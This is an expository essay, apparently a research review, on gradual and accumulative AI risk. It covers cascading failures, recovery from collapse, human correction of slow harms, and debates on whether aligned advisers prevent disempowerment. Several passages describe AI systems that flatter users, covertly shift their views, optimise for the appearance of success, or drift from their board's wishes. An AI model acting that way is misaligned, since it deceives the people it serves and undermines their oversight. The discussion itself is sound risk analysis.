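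She illustrates this with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. Each letter stands for a harm that has been building up:

- **Manipulation.** AI assistants and agents tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as people respond. Fake material is so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and nobody can easily tell whether a document or a message from a friend is genuine.
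- **Surveillance and erosion of trust.** Democracies monitor their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people change their behaviour because they think someone is watching.
- **Economic destabilisation.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
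- **Rights infringement.** Automated profiling leads to unfair treatment that people cannot easily challenge, and many are afraid to express dissent.

An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate, and small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

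The scenario explains why a society might cope badly with a blackout, but some of its parts matter much more than others. Surveillance and lost rights make the world of 2040 worse, yet Kasirzadeh barely says how they contribute to the final collapse. The cyberattack is deliberate misuse, though a solar storm or a faulty software update could play the same role. People also do little to resist along the way, which critics say of other gradual scenarios too.

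Kasirzadeh recognises that researchers have not yet measured how close society is to any such threshold. She proposes computer simulations and monitoring for early signs of instability. Until someone does this work, MISTER shows how the harms could combine, but not how likely that is.

### How gradual damage can cause an abrupt collapse

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues in 2010, presents a mathematical model that supports one part of the accumulative hypothesis, that damage can build up with limited effects until a little more brings everything down. A 2003 blackout in Italy prompted the work, because power stations need communication networks for control and those networks need electricity.

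The model has two networks of the same size. Each power station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station. If either fails, so does the other. A station or computer also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network. The process then runs as follows:

1. An accident destroys some power stations.
2. The computers that depended on them stop.
3. Other computers lose their connection to the main cluster and stop too.
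4. The power stations that depended on those computers stop, which cuts off more stations, and the failures pass back and forth until no more occur.

Suppose that the links in each network are random and that each station or computer has *k* links on average. If a share *p* of the stations survives the accident, the share *S* that still works at the end is the largest solution of

*S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*)) for one network alone

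*S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*))² for two interdependent networks

The expression in brackets is the chance that a station has at least one link to the surviving cluster. It is squared in the second equation because the station and its computer must both have such a link. With four links on average, the equations give these results:

| Stations destroyed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
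|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as the initial damage increases, but with two networks, the share still working falls from 37% to zero when the initial damage rises from 38% to 39%. Someone watching the earlier losses would have had little reason to expect this collapse.

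The result depends on how strictly the networks rely on each other. In the model, nothing has a backup or gets repaired. Later work by three of the same researchers showed that the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline if enough stations and computers can run independently. The model includes lost connections but no overloads, although Kasirzadeh cites it as showing that local failures can overload other components. An AI version would therefore need essential services that cannot run without one another, such as hospitals that depend entirely on an AI system whose data centre depends entirely on the same city's grid. Even then, the model covers only the collapse and not the recovery, and Italy had its electricity back within a day.

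### Collapse and recovery

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano claims that society will eventually be unable to recover from a correlated automation failure. He expects such a failure to come when people are already struggling with a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and expects frightened people to make it worse. He finds it hard to see how people could withstand it without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on machines. If society becomes good at stopping small failures, it may never experience a medium-sized one as a warning.

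If we remove the influence-seeking AI systems from Christiano's story, his claim that recovery would fail needs separate support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a collapse as irreversible only if people permanently lose the ability to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. By this definition, survivors could recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technology.

Past disasters give good reason to expect recovery. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War had regained their relative size within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima returned to its earlier growth trend by about 1975. In Vietnam, Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found no lasting effect of American bombing on poverty, literacy or population density by 2002. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the 14th century.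 The population took more than a century to recover, but governments, laws and trades survived.

Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as today's, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread globally. But world output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021, which is also evidence that an interconnected world can recover quickly when most of its workers and equipment survive.

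The stronger reason for doubt is that Japan and Vietnam could trade with countries the bombing had not damaged. A global collapse would leave no such countries, and survivors might also have lost the skills they needed. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, people there stopped writing for about four centuries, apparently because only a few palace scribes had known how. The Greeks later adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who had kept the skill. The evidence is also biased, since nobody would be around to study a collapse that killed everyone.

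Small disasters may help people prepare for large ones. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) studied population declines in 16 regions over 30,000 years and found that populations that declined more often became better at withstanding and recovering from later declines. This somewhat supports Christiano's worry about missing warnings, although the populations were mostly prehistoric farmers and foragers, who didn't depend on machines.

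A large nuclear war would be much worse than any of these disasters. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other scientists think less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Even if Xia and colleagues are right, something like a billion people could survive. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez judged it very unlikely that a collapse that killed 90% of people would lead to extinction, because the survivors would be spread around the world and could live off remaining supplies while they learned to farm. Her judgement is informed but concerns an event with no precedent, and it doesn't cover what kind of society the survivors would build.

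The nuclear route therefore requires few assumptions to reach a global catastrophe but more to reach an existential one. The accumulative route is uncertain at both stages, and whether it reaches the second depends on how completely people have handed essential work to AI. Electrical grids keep a few power stations that can start without outside electricity, which operators can use to restart the rest. An automated society would similarly need people who can supply food, water and medicine without AI, and equipment that runs without it. With these in place, even a worldwide failure of AI would probably be temporary. Otherwise, survivors would have to relearn the work while supplies ran out, and Christiano's claim would be plausible even without AI systems that seek influence.

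## Would people notice and correct the problem in time?

The main objection to all the pathways described so far is that people would stop the damage early, so society would never have to recover from a collapse. Carlsmith expects them to do so as long as the AI involved isn't seeking power.

### The case for containment

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows. A program that prices loans badly can ruin borrowers, but it won't try to gain control of the electricity grid or resist being switched off. He compares the damage to a plane crash, which may be terrible but is passive. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to a power-seeking system because they copy themselves, but they can't think about how to defeat the people fighting them. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard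 to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct such a problem before it became existential.

The argument is stronger for slow harms, because people get many chances to act. Suppose they have a 20% chance of correcting a harm each year. The chance that it lasts 30 years is then 0.8^30, or about 0.12%. An opponent that learned from each attempt could lower the yearly chance of correction over time, but a badly chosen target or a faulty program cannot.

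### What gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička adds that people do much more than switch machines off. He thinks gradual scenarios leave out feedback that slows a process down. For example, job losses could anger workers, who would then organise and hold automation back.

English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won rules on its use. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier workers. He also doubts that the whole world would move in the same direction. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and the others could learn from one region's bad experience.

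People may even react before the harm arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in how society works that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. If enough people believed a forecast of disempowerment and acted to prevent it, their reaction could make the forecast wrong.

These precedents are good evidence that people would resist, but weaker evidence that their resistance would succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the new machines stayed in use. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often brief, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not be as lucky with AI.

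### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect that people will have enough time to correct problems. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society though neither resembles a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published later that year, describes a long chain of causes between better AI and its effects on society. Somebody has to turn a model into a product, and organisations have to buy it and rearrange their work around it. People can intervene at each step. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving itself.

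Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the latest version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, STABL, in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They also call for a wide range of defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In July, Narayanan (2026) allowed for one exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, writing that the framework might stop working after a sudden break with the past, for instance if AI began to improve itself repeatedly.

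Cybersecurity provides a precedent. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, early internet worms briefly gave attackers a large advantage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Defenders caught up through better software, faster updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. For years, attackers have had free automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can, but defenders have adopted them too.

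*AI is not normal technology* argues that the framework's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions, which gives this some support. But these failures would not refute the framework's claim that adoption will be slow, because AI could become very persuasive and still take decades to change how hospitals and ministries work.

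A more serious problem is that this resilience mostly doesn't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build it, because doing so requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to act together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage.

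Slow adoption is also a better answer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment, which would happen slowly anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor share some of the worry about gradual harm. In their 2025 essay, they argue that if AI is a normal technology, growing inequality, concentrated power and the loss of social trust matter far more than catastrophic risks. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

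### Why people might not act

Part I of *What failure looks like* suggests that most people may never agree that something has gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem and support reforms, but the reforms would generally fail to fix it. Educated people would disagree in good faith, because almost everyone would be getting richer for a while and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

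People may also be watching for the wrong danger. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, describes how fears about AI safety dominated public debate in September 2026 and argues that talk of rogue superintelligent machines misdirects public concern. If so, people could be very worried about AI and still overlook a welfare office or bank that pursues the wrong target.

Even after people notice a problem, those who gain from the system may defend it. Carlsmith's argument covers resistance by the AI but not by its owners, customers or staff. A company that earns more because of a pricing program might fight to keep it running, even though the program itself won't. Jedlička's own account supports this point. He imagines a rich and politically influential bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of entrepreneurs, employees and suppliers whose income depends on AI. He also describes lock-in,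 where sunk costs, routines and the need to fit in with others make an early choice hard to reverse. For example, most trains in Britain still run on the standard gauge set by law in 1846.

Governments also face the risk that the first to act will lose out to the rest. Christiano expects that some states would slow AI down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Sinha quotes President Trump already describing AI as a contest, telling the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins AI "wins".

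Finally, people may judge whether to intervene by the same figures that the systems are improving. In Christiano's story, the systems are partly optimizing for the appearance of prosperity, and investors who try to use their profits to change the world get advisers who only persuade them that they have succeeded. Robodebt's false debts likewise counted as savings. A gamed measure can hide a harm until somebody uses a different one. Volkswagen, for example, sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The official results looked good for years, and the deception came out after university researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

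### Three slow harms

Experience gives some support to each of these replies, but also to the view that societies correct themselves. Three forms of pollution are useful test cases because the pollutants, like the AI systems in question, had no aims of their own.

#### CFCs and the ozone layer

Companies began making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 for refrigerators and later used them in spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had seen the ozone hole. Jedlička thinks people might likewise act on a prediction about AI.

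British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. An American satellite had recorded it too, but the software processing its data had flagged the lowest readings as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, and by 1996 rich countries had almost stopped making them for their own use.

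The protocol also dealt with the problem of falling behind by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which put those countries at a disadvantage. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that somebody was releasing one of the banned gases again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Even with this success, the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

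#### Leaded petrol

American filling stations began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923. Within two years, several workers at the plants that made the additive had died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research, most of which the industry then paid for.

For about four decades the leading expert was Robert Kehoe, an industry-funded scientist. He argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level, partly because he had also found it in Mexican villagers who lived far from cars. But the villagers used lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had no ties to the industry, estimated that typical Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. Nearly everyone had been exposed, so the levels considered normal already reflected contamination.

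American regulators began limiting lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution rules. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, closely following the fall in the amount used in petrol. This was strong evidence that petrol had been a major source of the lead in people's blood. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

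#### Greenhouse gases

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the amount would raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, yet the world emitted over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 1990.

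People know that fossil fuels cause harm, but still get about four-fifths of the world's energy from them. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world. Jedlička mentions fossil fuels as a risk that may have become clear only after people depended on them.

Climate policy gives some evidence that countries can slow down without falling behind. Britain has roughly halved the greenhouse gases it emits on its own territory since 1990, while its economy has grown by more than half. Part of the reduction came from importing goods it used to make, but much came from replacing coal. The price of solar panels also fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, which made it easier for other countries to follow. AI is a harder case, because a state that restrained it might also give up a military advantage, and no cheap substitute is in sight.

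### How long correction took

The table compares these harms with the algorithmic cases. "Recognised" is the date of the first serious public warning, and "corrected" is the date the main source of harm stopped.

| Harm | Began | Recognised | Corrected | From recognition to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty update | July 2024 | Within minutes | Withdrawn after 78 minutes | About an hour |
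| GPT-4o's flattery update | April 2025 | Within days | Withdrawal began 28 April 2025 | Days |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Late 2016 | November 2019 | 3 years |
| CFCs | Around 1930 | 1974 | 1996, in rich countries | 22 years |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1923 | 1924 | 1996 | 72 years |
| Pricing software at German petrol stations | 2017 | 2018, as a possibility | Not clearly | 8 years so far |
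| Facebook's ranking in Myanmar (effect disputed) | By 2012 | 2012 | Not clearly | 14 years so far |
| Greenhouse gases | 18th century | 1979 | Not yet | 47 years so far |

Some of these dates are debatable. Counting from Patterson's work instead of the workers' deaths would reduce the figure for leaded petrol from 72 years to 31. The table also leaves out any harm that nobody has noticed yet, so it probably makes societies look more alert than they are.

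The fastest corrections, at CrowdStrike and OpenAI, followed obvious failures that one company could reverse. Slow harms were harder to see, so who controlled the evidence mattered a lot. Independent scientists studied the ozone layer from the start, while the lead industry paid for most of the research on its own product.

A small number of producers does not guarantee a quick correction, since few companies made the lead additive, just as few made CFCs. But DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could expect to sell their replacements, while the additive was the Ethyl Corporation's main business. This comparison supports the reply that those who profit from a system will defend it. It also suggests making sure that they can profit from its replacement.

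### When the objection holds

These cases suggest that people will correct a harm from AI in time if they meet four conditions:

1. Somebody can measure the harm without relying on the figures that the system is improving, or on other AI with the same blind spots.
2. People can do without the system because they have a substitute or have kept the older way of working.
3. Whoever stops first does not lose too much by it, or can get rivals to stop as well.
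4. The harm leaves people with the power to act on what they have learned.

OpenAI's flattery update met all four conditions. A correlated failure usually meets the first, because everyone sees it, but may not meet the second. Greenhouse gases meet the first and fourth but have long failed the other two, which is why so little has changed despite decades of clear evidence.

The fourth condition is the most important for gradual disempowerment, and the historical cases barely test it. CFCs, lead and polluted air did not take away people's ability to vote or strike. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the harm is the loss of these kinds of influence, so Jedlička's protesters would have less leverage the longer they waited.

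Suppose that, as in the earlier calculation, people have a 20% chance of correcting the harm in the first year, but that this chance then shrinks by a tenth every year as they lose influence. They would have a 59% chance of correcting the harm within five years, a 29% chance of correcting it later, and a 12% chance of never correcting it. If the chance stayed at 20% a year, they would almost certainly correct it eventually. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly people's ability to correct such harms is changing. The evidence that AI has already reduced that ability is weak, so for now people probably still have most of the power they would need.

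## Would AI that does what its users want prevent these outcomes?

AI that told the truth and followed instructions could make people much better at correcting harms while they still have the power to do so. A company's AI would warn the board about decisions shareholders would regret, and a minister's AI would explain what a new law would do. Some researchers think such AI would prevent most of the catastrophes that competition might otherwise cause. Others think people could lose control even if every system did what its user asked.

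In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that even if engineers align AI with its users and developers, people will voluntarily give it more and more power until it controls the future. A reader commenting on the piece found it hard to tell whether Kulveit and colleagues meant that most people would never get an AI that represented them, or that people would lose influence even if everybody had one. Even people with faithful AI might also come to want different things because AI had shaped their culture. The dispute is about whose wishes AI serves, whether the people it serves can act together, and how they came to have those wishes.

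### Christiano's objection to the Production Web

In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Christiano asked why the shareholders in the Production Web end up with nothing. He agreed that competition would push firms to automate and to produce as much as they could. But he argued that a firm whose AI served its shareholders could do the same, trade as fast as its rivals, earn similar profits and spend them on whatever its shareholders wanted, presumably including food and clean air. Competition affects how firms produce, but it doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. If the firms let their shareholders die, their AI must have stopped serving those shareholders, which is a failure of alignment.

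Critch answered with an example in which an automated chief executive always follows its board's instructions, yet the company drifts away from what the board wanted. At first the board meets with the AI regularly and corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI might warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

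To Christiano, an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That arithmetic applies to a company only if small errors accumulate uncorrected.

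Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the board's checks required. If a small team could do them in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and the main problem was competition so fierce that the company could not spare the time. If the checks required a large fraction of the effort it took to train the AI, the AI was badly misaligned.

They also disagreed about how heavily competition penalises people who spend money on anything except growth. Christiano imagined investing 95% of his income in a world where the average is 99%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, his share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss is smaller still if wealth simply grows in proportion to the share of income that people invest:

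| Share of income invested | Growth in wealth while the average grows 10,000-fold | Share of the world's wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700 times | 17% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |

This supports Christiano's view for large owners, whose living costs are a tiny part of their income. Someone with a few shares who has to spend half the income from them would lose almost all their relative influence, though they would also be about 100 times richer. The calculation assumes that everyone earns the same return and that nobody seizes property. Christiano accepted that war or insecure property rights could change the result, and therefore thought people should discuss treaties that would prevent them.

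Critch expected the damage to come earlier, from many small advantages. In his scenario, one country lets a subculture of ruthlessly efficient firms grow, its rival copies them to keep up, and the firms in both countries cooperate better with one another than the two governments do. Christiano asked for an example of such cooperation, since an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese ones would lose business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But firms that served their shareholders could make the same agreement, so this example does not explain why ruthless firms would win.

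Rohin Shah thought the story would no longer seem very plausible if either poor coordination or AI misalignment became much less severe, and Critch agreed. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether competing firms would align their AI well enough and keep it aligned. If AI is to repair its own misalignment, as Davidson expects, the boards in Critch's story would have to keep that research going while cutting everything that slowed them down.

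### Whose AI is it?

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent these outcomes. Jan Kulveit, speaking only for himself, gave part of the reason in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). He expects the most capable AI to come from powerful companies or governments, and the process that creates it to shape what it is aligned with. By then, he expects, weaker AI will already have made people less useful to those institutions. He wrote that people who expect future AI to protect them tend instead to imagine a faithful representative running in their own garage.

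Kulveit also described what he called a shell game in his conversations. People answer worries about the economy by saying that the state will redistribute income. They answer worries about the state by citing culture and democratic institutions, and worries about culture by citing the economy or the state again. Each answer is reasonable, but AI would reduce all three systems' need for people at the same time. This is a good criticism of the answers, though it doesn't show that all three systems would fail. One reader replied that people mostly dismiss the scenario because a short summary makes it sound unlikely.

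Six months later, Davidson claimed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad, Kulveit thinks people could still be disempowered. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees with Davidson. The dispute is only partly about this definition, because Davidson said he would worry much less about a world with even the weaker kind of alignment than about power-seeking AI.

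Kulveit's main example is government. If the American government's AI serves the state as an institution, he expects officials to end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president instead, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist. He compares the first case to Britain, where officials collect taxes in the king's name but the king has almost no say in how they do it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud also wondered how kings with absolute power had become figureheads.

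Another reader objected that the British kings' loss of power looks more like a takeover than a gradual decline. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and the kings who gave up the rest of their power had seen what happened to those who refused. Davidson also asked why officials who saw their influence shrinking would not change the AI's goals. He doesn't think approving an AI's proposals is necessarily bad, because if the AI understood people's interests better than officials did, refusing to let it decide could be a grave mistake.

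Firms have a similar problem deciding whom the AI should serve. Another commenter on Critch's essay pointed out that raising a company's share price is not the same as benefiting its shareholders. An AI could follow its instructions and maximise the share price by polluting a river that the shareholders drink from.

Critch cited a story by Katja Grace of AI Impacts as an example of aligned AI that sacrifices long-term values. In the story, a businessman called Bob gets a thriving company, and in exchange the AI gets distant resources he doesn't care about. But Grace wrote that the AI also had to be misaligned for this to happen, so the story doesn't quite make Critch's point. A simpler version would make it, because an AI that only obeyed Bob could still use up everyone else's future for his company if nobody stopped him.

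### When everyone has a faithful adviser

Suppose these problems are solved, and every citizen and firm has an AI adviser that is honest, understands what its user wants and follows instructions. Two competing firms decide each year whether to keep human checks on their automated decisions. The table shows one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars. The numbers are invented.

| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
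|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its checks | 3 | 1 |
| Firm drops its checks | 4 | 2 |

The firm earns $1 million more this year by dropping its checks, whatever the rival does. A faithful adviser that considers only this year's profit has to recommend dropping them. Both firms follow this advice, and each earns $2 million instead of the $3 million it would have earned if both had kept their checks.

Good advisers would notice this and suggest that the firms agree to keep their checks. A promise alone doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but the firms will face the same choice again next year. Suppose a firm that catches its rival cheating drops its own checks for good. The cheating firm gains $1 million a year until its rival finds out and loses $1 million a year afterwards. If firms value each year's profit 10% less than the previous year's, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for at least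 seven years. If they are more impatient and value it 30% less, two years is enough.

Advisers could draft the terms, predict what would happen without them and look for signs of cheating. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in reply to Critch that even AI that was bad at cooperating could help its users design AI that was good at it. Like Davidson, the researcher Carl Shulman thought that a few leaders warned by honest AI could agree to stop a dangerous race. He added that the leading states could slow down and still stay ahead of everyone else. Leaders would also fear for their own lives, he thought, which would motivate them as the fear of nuclear war does, and much more strongly than climate change does. In his view, AI that really tried to help its users and didn't lie to them would remove most of the risk.

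An agreement is harder to maintain if cheating brings a lasting lead. If the cheater could go on earning $4 million a year after its rival found out, cheating would be profitable however quickly the rival noticed, so the rival would have to discover the plan before the lead was secure. Governments could solve this problem for firms by fining them more than $1 million a year for dropping checks. Each firm would then do better by keeping the checks, whatever its rival did. Firms might need the government's help anyway, since competition law can forbid such agreements between rivals.

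Countries have no government above them, so they would have to check one another. Davidson explained why this might fail even with very capable AI. To be sure that a rival's AI would keep a promise, one country's AI might need to inspect all of the rival AI's training data and code. The rival would refuse, because the inspecting AI might pass on secrets, and the rival could not trust that AI without inspecting it first. A neutral inspector that both sides had examined would avoid the problem, but they would have to build it together before they trusted each other.

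Honest advisers could also be wrong. In another comment on Critch's essay, a reader imagined military AI that sincerely recommends threatening automatic retaliation, tells the country's leaders exactly what it has done, and starts a war that neither side wanted. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such power to AI that was bad at forecasting. The commenter replied that leaders might see AI outperform people in many other fields and assume it was better at forecasting too. AI that is good at most tasks may still judge a crisis badly, so leaders would need to test its judgment in crises separately.

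### People with nothing to bargain with

The two firms can reach an agreement that benefits them both but harms other people. Suppose each firm would gain $1 million a year by replacing its staff, and the staff of both firms would lose a total of $10 million a year. If the staff paid the firms a total of $3 million a year to keep them on, everyone would be better off than with automation, and their advisers could find that deal in seconds. But if the staff can afford only $1 million a year, there is no deal, even if every adviser does its job perfectly.

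Staff who can strike don't need to pay to keep their jobs. If a strike would cost each firm $2 million, neither firm would gain by replacing people. Once AI can do the work, a strike costs the firms nothing, so the staff lose, even though they want the same thing as before and their advisers are just as good.

Richard Ngo (2026) makes the general point behind this example in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. He uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. Economists tend to ask what people would gain from one more trade, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side gets if talks fail, and changing it can greatly change the deal. For instance, a ruler who occasionally executes people for disloyalty can make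 everyone else punish dissidents for him.

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson made a related argument in *Economics versus Politics* (2013), warning that correcting a market failure can damage a country's later politics and, as a result, its economy. One reader of Ngo's essay objected that economists can already explain threats and commitments with repeated games, like the one between the two firms. They can, but the staff still have nothing to threaten with.

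Ngo names Christiano and Shulman among those who rely heavily on economic reasoning about AI, and he doubts that AI could transform society by arranging huge numbers of private deals. He leaves most of the criticism of such ideas to his readers, so he doesn't argue in the essay that aligned AI would be insufficient. He also credits economic thinkers with correctly predicting how AI would spread and how much money would go into it. He suggests that economic reasoning may work best in the short term, while institutions stay roughly the same.

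Owning property would give people something to bargain with. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the money to invest and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, and the state wouldn't have to decide every year whether to keep paying them. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. People who live on investments therefore depend on whoever enforces property rights, and they could no longer strike if that enforcement changed.

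### Where the wishes come from

An AI adviser can faithfully do what its user wants while other AI systems change what the user wants. Kulveit argues that culture largely determines what consumers want, though economists usually take those wants as given, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence what people want to buy and vote for. He claims that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have almost no money, influence what Elon Musk thinks. If so, wealth does not protect a person's opinions from influence very well.

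Davidson expects people to keep control of culture because they will own the AI that produces it and will avoid ideas they see ruining others. The reply on Kulveit's behalf was that people already publish clickbait for money. An owner could tell a perfectly obedient AI to write whatever gets the most attention, which would serve the owner at readers' expense. Owning the AI therefore doesn't guarantee that people keep control of culture, since owners compete for attention too.

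Readers' own AI advisers could warn them, but only if companies sold advisers that did so. Davidson considered how companies might fail to offer honest AI even if they knew how to build it. Customers prefer to hear that they are right, and have given flattering models higher ratings, while governments want AI that justifies their policies. Companies that sell flattering AI might then deny it, even to themselves. Davidson did not consider the danger very great, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to subjects where they can't. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want honest advice for themselves.

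Another reader was more hopeful, pointing out that French aristocrats read Voltaire even though he attacked them, because few writers were as witty. AI would make witty writing plentiful. Groups that defended human interests might pay for only 1% of what AI wrote and still make it about as engaging as the rest, so people could choose whichever they preferred. This would work well against crude propaganda, but less well if AI had already changed people's preferences. The experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views for eight weeks suggests that such changes are slow, however.

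People who noticed the change could use honest advisers to protect their own wealth and opinions. Davidson points out that this might not be enough if society made its most important choices by vote. A well-advised minority could keep its share of the world's wealth and still be outvoted.

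## How likely are these pathways compared with an AI takeover?

No survey seems to have compared all of these pathways directly with an AI takeover. The closest attempt dates from August 2020, before Critch described the Production Web or Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, so it is more useful as a record of opinion at the time than as a guide to current opinion.

### The survey of 2020

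Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Two scenarios were takeovers, one by a single hostile superintelligence and one by the influence-seeking systems in Part II of *What failure looks like*. A third came from Part I of that essay, and the remaining two were war and deliberate misuse.

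The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". (Medians need not add up to 100%.) The mean for Part I was 18%, slightly more than the 16% for each takeover scenario. As a group, these researchers considered the pursuit of proxies about as likely to be the cause as either kind of takeover.

These figures are conditional on a catastrophe happening, so they don't measure how likely one is. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the researchers' estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. Someone who gives Part I an 18% share of the risk would put its probability at 1.8% if their overall estimate is 10%, but at 0.018% if it is 0.1%.

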